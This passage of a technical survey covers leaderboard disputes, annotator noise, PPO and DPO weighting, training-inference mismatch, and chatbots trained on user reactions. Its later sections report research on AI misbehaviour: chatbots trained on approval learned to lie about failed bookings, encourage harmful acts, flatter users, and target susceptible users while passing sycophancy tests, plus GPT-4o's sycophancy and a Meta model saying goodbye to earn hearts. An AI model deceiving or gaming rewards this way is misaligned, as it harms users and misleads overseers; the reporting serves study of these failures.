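A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a typical error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. For the best of 20 variants to gain 100 points, their scores would have to vary by more than 50 points. That is far more than chance would produce with that many votes, so the variants would have to differ in actual strength. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note on the Arena's side, argues that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

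That defence works only if the votes measure quality. If voters like long, cheerful answers, a company with 27 variants can find the one that pleases them most, and it will keep its score in later voting because new voters have the same taste. LMArena's reply therefore addresses noise better than it addresses bias. When Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone, an experimental version of Llama 4 was among the models that dropped.

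LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree less than they appear to about who received the data. LMArena puts the share for open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to proprietary models, which leaves 38.6% for the rest, close to LMArena's figure. Google and OpenAI alone received about 40%. Access matters because companies can train on the votes. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts on which a model judges the answers. LMArena replies that this result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

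LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, much as a search engine puts the results it expects to be best at the top. Weighting can compensate for that, but not for the retirement of models, which can no longer be compared with newer ones. Singh and colleagues found that the site had silently withdrawn 205 of 243 models. LMArena promised to mark retired models, and in September 2025 it began labelling the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes.

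### When raters disagree

Nvidia filtered disagreement out of its training data. Annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and another 22% with an average near zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing the judgments that differ most leaves ones that agree more.

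Filtering also removes information. In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split among annotators is evidence that two answers are equally good, and Nvidia discarded the pairs with such splits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and model judges follow human ratings less closely when annotators disagree or the answers are similar in quality. The suspected reason is that people agree on most of the examples in the training data.

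Another option is to keep every label and allow for mistakes in the loss. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reverses 5% of labels. If Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and ε is the share of reversed labels, then

P(judge picks A) = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε (1 − σ(Δ)).

Suppose the model scores A 5 points higher than B, but the judge picks B. The ordinary loss is 5.0, and training strongly corrects the scores. If the loss allows for a 5% chance that the judge chose wrongly (ε = 0.05), it falls to 2.9 and the correction is only about a ninth as strong, because judge error is now the likelier explanation. The 2020 summarisation paper returned to the ordinary loss. The allowance suits random errors, but not a preference for longer answers that judges share.

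Annotators also differ in how often they are wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a separate table of errors for each annotator. Like many click models, it uses expectation maximisation, in this case to jointly estimate these errors and which answers are better. The approach goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene.

Such a table can reveal a bias that a single reliability score hides. An annotator who is correct 90% of the time when the left answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the right answer is better, leans to the left, while one who is correct 75% of the time in both cases does not. The paper calculates its reliability score by averaging the two rates, so both annotators score 0.75. But if every annotator prefers longer answers, the method will rate longer answers as better, because the annotators are its only evidence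 of the truth.

### Ratings against comparisons

Lambert writes that developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as extra information. Even when labelers say how strongly they prefer an answer, developers usually reduce this to a win or a loss. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes the same practice in major open-source projects.

The Nvidia study is the most direct test of the choice between ratings and comparisons, because the same pairs of answers received both. The researchers trained reward models of the same size on each type of data and tested them on RewardBench.

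| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

In the third row, each comparison's loss is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators thought the winner was. This removes most of the difference, so plain comparisons may do worse mainly because they omit the size of the preference. The result agrees with the translation study, in which a reward model trained on students' ratings also did slightly better than one trained on their choices. Neither study shows that people rate more reliably than they compare. Nvidia's annotators saw both answers before they finished rating, and when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of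 cases.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like most from comparisons alone. For example, one model might win narrowly on 60 prompts because of its style and lose badly on 40 because of factual errors. Comparisons would record 60 wins and 40 losses, but not the size of each. Whitfill and Slocum also collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. Training on these judgments as well as comparisons gave better results on benchmarks such as ArenaHard than training on comparisons alone.

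Model judges are also easier to distract when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer of a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores. When the two answers were designed to be equal in quality, judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Some of the robustness of separate scoring may come from coarse scores, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss real differences. The experiment tested four open models and did not include human judges.

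### A click model for copied answers

Researchers have rarely applied click models to reward modelling, but Hao Wang and colleagues used one for implicit feedback in 2026. They assume that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act, just as, under the examination hypothesis, users click a result only if they look at it and find it relevant. Two small networks estimate the probability of liking an answer and the probability of acting. As in a click model, training alternates between estimating which uncopied answers users liked anyway and updating the networks.

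The researchers hid the explicit judgments in three data sets and simulated which answers users would copy. The table shows the share of variation in the real judgments that each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IPS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
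| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Joint model, without learning t | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Joint model | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain IPS improved results on one data set, made no real difference on another and made them worse on the third. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of negative feedback, because their version of IPS counted every uncopied answer as disliked. Joachims and colleagues could ignore unclicked results because they summed only over relevant ones, but the loss for this reward model needs examples of both liked and disliked answers.

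The joint model did best, and language models trained against it also scored higher on safety tests. Like click models, though, it may not be able to separate the two probabilities from the log alone. In search, documents that move between ranks help separate them, but here both probabilities depend on the same prompt and answer. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the model already correctly estimates which uncopied answers users liked. The experiments included no copies or clicks by real users.

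## Logged probabilities in language model training, 2017–2026

RLHF rarely records a propensity with human feedback, but its reinforcement learning step usually uses something close to one. OpenAI's language model papers all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

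PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the batch, so the batch becomes a small, very recent log. PPO calculates the ratio

r_t = π(y_t | y_<t, x) / π_old(y_t | y_<t, x)

for each token y_t, where π_old is the model before the first update. Training then maximises the average of

min( r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ).

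The advantage, A_t, is how much better the result was than expected. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the model translates the thunderstorm sentence with "heavy" 70% of the time, "violent" 20% and "severe" 10%. It draws "violent", which has an advantage of 1, and training makes three passes over this sample with a step size of 0.1.

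| Pass | Probability of "violent" | Ratio | Ratio after clipping | Change to the strength of "violent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.080 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 1.12 | 1.12 | +0.087 |
| 3 | 25.2% | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0 |

By the third pass, the ratio has exceeded the limit. Raising the probability further no longer improves the objective, so the updates stop, but clipping does not bring the ratio back down. If "violent" had an advantage of −1 and updates from other samples had raised its ratio to 1.26, the minimum would be the unclipped value, −1.26, and training would still lower the word's probability.

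If A_t were a plain reward, r_t A_t would be one term of an IPS estimate. Clipped IPS also limits the ratio r_t, but to reduce variance, whereas PPO's limit of 1.2 is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one. Like clipped IPS, PPO is conservative, since its objective never exceeds the unclipped version.

PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average without clipping was negative because that version failed badly on one task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

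Schulman and colleagues credit the unclipped objective, which uses the ratio, to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford. Kakade and Langford later worked on advertising logs with Alexander Strehl in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*.

### A reference model is not a propensity

PPO uses its ratio to weight text that the model has just written and a reward model has scored. The human comparisons used to train the reward model are not weighted this way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not weight them this way either. It trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no new samples.

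It relies on the result that the best policy under RLHF's penalty is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is the starting model, known in DPO as the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. When a judge prefers A to B, the loss is

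−log σ( β log [π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)] ).

In the earlier example with β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of "violent" from 20% to 40% and lowered that of "heavy" from 70% to 52%. The difference between the log ratios is ln(0.40/0.20) − ln(0.52/0.70) = 0.99, which, apart from rounding, recovers the one-point gap between their rewards.

The fraction π/ρ resembles an IPS weight, but it measures how far the model has moved and does not change how much a comparison counts. If μ is the policy that produced the answers, correcting for its choices would mean multiplying each pair's loss by

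π(A | x) π(B | x) / (μ(A | x) μ(B | x)).

DPO has no such factor. Its loss is the same whether μ produced this pair almost every time or once in a thousand attempts, and μ can be a different model from ρ. With unlimited data and a model able to fit every preference exactly, omitting the factor would do no harm. Otherwise, as with two-tower click models, the old policy's choices affect which errors remain after training.

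A 2024 variant, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), multiplies the loss by a weight based on the current model's probability of the answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that this weight leaves out the denominator, which is the old model's probability of the answers. The correction is right only if the old model was equally likely to produce every answer.

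### New comparisons or old ones

Collecting new comparisons as the model changes avoids importance weights. Ziegler and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training two summarisation models with 60,000 labels each. People judged only the original model's output for the offline model, but also judged new output during training for the online model.

According to the paper's introduction, labelers preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. In its results table, the figure is 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The two approaches performed about equally well on cheerful or descriptive prose, which needed only 5,000 labels.

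Each figure compares one training run with another, so much of the difference may be due to chance. In the same table, the online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more data should have helped. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that the online model's lead on ROUGE, the automatic score for summaries, may be largely noise.

Online collection was hard to run as well. A bug in any part stopped the whole process, and by the time anyone noticed a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches instead, training the model between batches.

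More recent experiments by Ackermann and colleagues compare DPO with methods that generate new answers during training but get no new judgments of them. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries. A large reward model, instead of people, labeled the training data and judged the results.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
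| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO (a related method for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% |
| Corrected reward model | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

New answers helped the two smaller models, but DPO did better on the two larger ones. Only the Pythia 1B figures are averages of several runs, so this pattern may not be reliable. DPO and WPO also did better when there were few comparisons.

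### Putting the weights back

The last row of the table comes from a method that restores the missing factor, though in the reward model's loss rather than DPO's. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the starting model's answers may not be the best for those of a later model. Their method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the starting model's answers.
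2. Train the language model against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current language model is more likely to produce.
4. Continue training the language model, with the KL penalty now measured from its latest version instead of the starting model.

The corrected model in the table went through two rounds of retraining. Each weight is the product of ratios given above, taken over two complete answers, so the weights vary enormously. To limit this variation, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

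After such heavy flattening, the weights may contribute little. In a separate test on the smallest model, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without changing the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. About two-thirds of the gain came from the penalty, and the remaining third is based on single training runs. The total gain held up with a different simulated judge, GPT-4.1 nano, under which PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and the full method won 70.4%.

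Ackermann and colleagues note that the method needs the starting model's probability for every answer in the data, so it cannot use comparisons of answers from an unknown model. The advertising researchers would have recognised this limitation.

### Two programs, two probabilities

PPO assumes that π_old is the policy that generated the text. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in August that this is false in common training systems, which load the same model into two programs, a fast one such as vLLM to generate text and another to calculate the updates. The two would agree in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which differs between the programs. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

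*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training and inference programs used identical weights and gave most tokens in the sentence nearly the same probability. After "states", however, the training program gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a new paragraph.

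The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network at every layer. A small rounding difference can change which parts the model uses. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the two programs used the same parts in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions checked.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested whether disagreement between the generating and training programs matters by introducing a generating program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. The test trained a mixture-of-experts model to solve mathematics problems. With vLLM as the generating program, the average training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while the score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, both kept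 rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. The runs differed only in whether the programs disagreed, so disagreement alone can make training fail.

It does not always do so. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the disagreement shrinks when the updates are smaller, so it does not come from rounding alone. They propose reducing the size of the updates over time as a remedy.

### Truncated importance sampling

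The correct weight for a token compares the model in training with the program that generated the text. *TRIAGE* (2026) splits it into two factors:

π / π_sampler = (π / π_old) × (π_old / π_sampler).

PPO already includes the first factor, which starts at 1 and changes as training updates the model. The second is the disagreement between the programs. Yao and colleagues multiply each token's PPO term by

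min( π_old / π_sampler, C ),

where C is a fixed limit, often 2. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.15, the weight is 1.5. If the figures are 0.01 and 0.30, the ratio is 30 and the weight is 2. This is truncated importance sampling (TIS), and it is much closer to clipped IPS than PPO's own clipping is, because it corrects for how the data arose and accepts some bias to reduce the variance.

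A weight for each token ignores how the disagreement affected the preceding text. A weight for the whole answer would include that effect, but Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, shows how quickly such weights grow with length. If the ratio averages 1.1 per token, the weight is 2.6 for ten tokens and about 13,780 for a hundred. A rule that discards answers with extreme weights would then discard mostly long ones, even if each step was just as good.

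Yao and colleagues listed five training packages that had added TIS within about two weeks of their first post. TIS also allowed faster training. Generating text took about 70% of the training time for one 32-billion-parameter model, and storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 speeds up generation but widens the disagreement. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that 8-bit generation clearly hurt the results without TIS and matched 16-bit generation with it.

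The later lecture *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that TIS does not always help when the disagreement is small, and that uncapped weights can make training crash.

Yu and colleagues compared several remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each model on school mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests and three runs.

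| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Weights without a limit | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop, which ignores tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| More precise 16-bit numbers | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

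TIS raised each model's score by less than a point. The 0.4-point gain on the first model means little, because the results with TIS had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs.

A rounding difference of a given size changes the ratio much more for improbable tokens, so a fixed limit mostly affects those. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling, which uses a limit of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training program's probability for the token. The limit is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.2 for one with 90%. The method came first on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was under a point.

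Other researchers address the cause or change the training objective. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a technique that records which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled each token and uses the same parts during training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) replaces the usual objective with one designed for text generated by a different policy.

### Recording the probability when it is used

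Yahoo's and Microsoft's researchers had learned to record the probability of each choice when the system made it, but common language model packages recalculated it afterwards with the training program. At first, vLLM could not return the probabilities it had sampled from, because the values it returned left out the final adjustments. Yao and colleagues wrote a patch, and *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* later listed the problem as fixed. Yu and colleagues now state the old rule that the generating program's probability must be the value recorded at sampling.

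They do not credit it to the earlier work. They cite a 2008 statistics paper on truncated importance sampling and a 2018 paper on distributed game-playing agents, but none of the papers on logged clicks or advertisements. Ackermann and colleagues trace their weights to a statistics paper from 2000 and do not cite the click or advertising papers either. Translation researchers did make the connection. In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues cited the Bing study and stated that IPS works only if the log includes the old policy's probabilities.

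This looks more like independent rediscovery than forgetting. Engineers knew about importance weights, which PPO had used for years, and Li's guide credits a 2021 paper with separating the policy that collected the data from the one that limits the updates. The mistake was assuming that two programs with the same model weights are the same policy. Comparing recorded probabilities with recalculated ones would have exposed the error.

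Training can still deteriorate when the right probabilities are recorded. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also compared recalculated and recorded probabilities in PPO-style training without TIS. With recalculated probabilities, the reward eventually fell to nearly zero. With recorded ones it fell to about 0.4, and with the matching program it stayed at about 0.93. The training program still calculates the updates, and an update that makes a token more likely in that program may not make it more likely in the program that generates text. In a check of the first ten training steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction.

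### What public chat logs leave out

A company can correct its own training records, but outside researchers can use only what a published log contains. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations released in 2023 by the group behind Chatbot Arena, includes each conversation's text, language, model name and moderation labels. It has no fields for token probabilities or sampling settings, and a model name such as "gpt-4" does not identify a dated version.

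If even one setting, such as temperature, is missing, the propensity can't be known. Temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last column below gives the IPS weight of a logged "violent" for a new policy that always chooses that word.

| Temperature | "Heavy" | "Violent" | "Severe" | Weight |
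|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 13.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | None, because "violent" never appears |

A researcher who knew the temperature, the exact version and any hidden instructions could recalculate an open model's probabilities approximately. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn.

Even complete records would not make IPS practical for whole answers, because the weights grow quickly with the length of the answer. The records would be more useful for choices with few options. If a company picked the model version or the hidden instructions at random and recorded the probability, researchers could use old conversations to estimate how users would have reacted to a different mix of versions or instructions. Without that record, a model may get better reactions only because it received easier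 questions, the same distortion as in the kidney stone study.

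## Chatbots trained on their own users' reactions, 2022–2026

Hired labelers judge answers to other people's questions. A company with millions of users can learn from the reactions of the people who asked the questions, at little extra cost, but it has to decide which reactions mean that an answer was good. Search engineers had already found that some obvious choices are wrong.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's main long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success. Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison.

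To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so that number can't be used to measure success. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling or less because they gave up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its success measure, since satisfied people come back more often.

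Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.4 and lowers sessions per user to 9.5. The total rises to 22,800, although people are already using the search engine less. If sessions per user later fall to eight, the total drops to 19,200.

### Feedback from a partner in a game

People have more reason to give honest feedback when they benefit from the result. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used a game in which a person and a computer agent collect cards together. The person typed instructions, then pressed a positive or negative button while watching the agent carry them out. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on all the feedback so far.

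Feedback from earlier rounds came from older versions of the agent, so they weighted it. An action a with reward r changed the agent in proportion to

min(1, π(a) / π_old(a)) × r × ∇log π(a),

where π_old is the version that took the action. This is clipped IPS with a limit of 1. If the old version took a bad turn half the time and the current one takes it 5% of the time, the complaint counts for only a tenth as much. Without the weight, complaints about actions that the agent has nearly abandoned would cause the largest updates.

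Over 11 rounds, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points, and a follow-up test showed that people adapting to the agent did not explain all of the gain. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 7% of the rewards were wrong. But the players were paid crowd workers who had passed a quiz, and they lost points when the agent did badly, so they had more at stake in their ratings than chatbot users usually do.

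### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when some users approve of answers that harm them. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they simulated users with language models. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

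Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
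- **Politics:** the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic because simulated users who made the harmful choice had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot.

The researchers thought it especially unrealistic for every user in the therapy setting to reward harmful answers, so they also tried making only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented approval rates shows why training favours this.

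| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy has the highest average, and a company watching that average would see a one-point improvement. Neither more data nor a loss that allows for random labeling errors would help, because the susceptible users consistently approve. Hired labelers are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

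The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

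The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of susceptible users is enough to produce the effect, which makes the result depend less on how realistic the average simulated user was.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

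OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

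OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, a thumbs reward favours the flattering answer by 0.2, and another change favours it by 0.15. The frank answer still leads if only one of these two changes is added to the main reward. If both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

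OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no test of the update without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. But it said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

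The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the winning version in the A/B tests won because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. This measure is close to sessions per user, which Bing had chosen so as not to reward bad results. Sessions per user suits a search engine because people who can't find anything have a reason to leave, but people may return to a flattering chatbot even when its advice is bad.

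In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would not necessarily solve this problem. The changes it promised in the second depend less on users' approval. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI did not promise in either explanation to stop training on thumbs ratings.

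### Hearts on Meta AI

In July 2025, Meta published a more precise measurement of what such a reward does. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the company's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message by holding a finger on it. Only about one answer in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was linked to 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings to 7% lower odds. People who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it, so these figures don't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

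Researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They chose the examples so that 10% had hearts and counted the rest as negatives, although most people never react to anything. The model scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

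Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. Only the weight of the heart reward differed. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
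| Answers that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change from baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well beyond chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats a million prompts as independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

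The answers became more cheerful but not longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with a new goodbye each time.

The farewells came from a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This resembles position bias in search, but unlike a web page, which can't move itself to the top of the results, a chatbot can bring a conversation to its end by saying goodbye. Training therefore taught the model to say goodbye, because that led to the situation in which people give hearts.

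The researchers controlled the problem by choosing a smaller weight, and considered the moderate version a good balance. They suggested that future work reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. That might still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

They also checked whether a reward model can learn from reactions to single answers instead of comparisons. From an existing set of paired answers, they kept one of each pair at random and labeled it good or bad. A model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for anyone who has only thumbs or hearts to learn from, but every answer in the test had been deliberately judged, whereas 99.9% of Meta's answers drew no heart.

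### Complaints and praise inside conversations

Users also react in their next message, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking the question again. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations.

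Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both logs, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts came from users who tried to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Complaints looked more promising because they often explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the user's complaint. They then trained two older models to imitate the new answers. The table shows the WildChat results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better.

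| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

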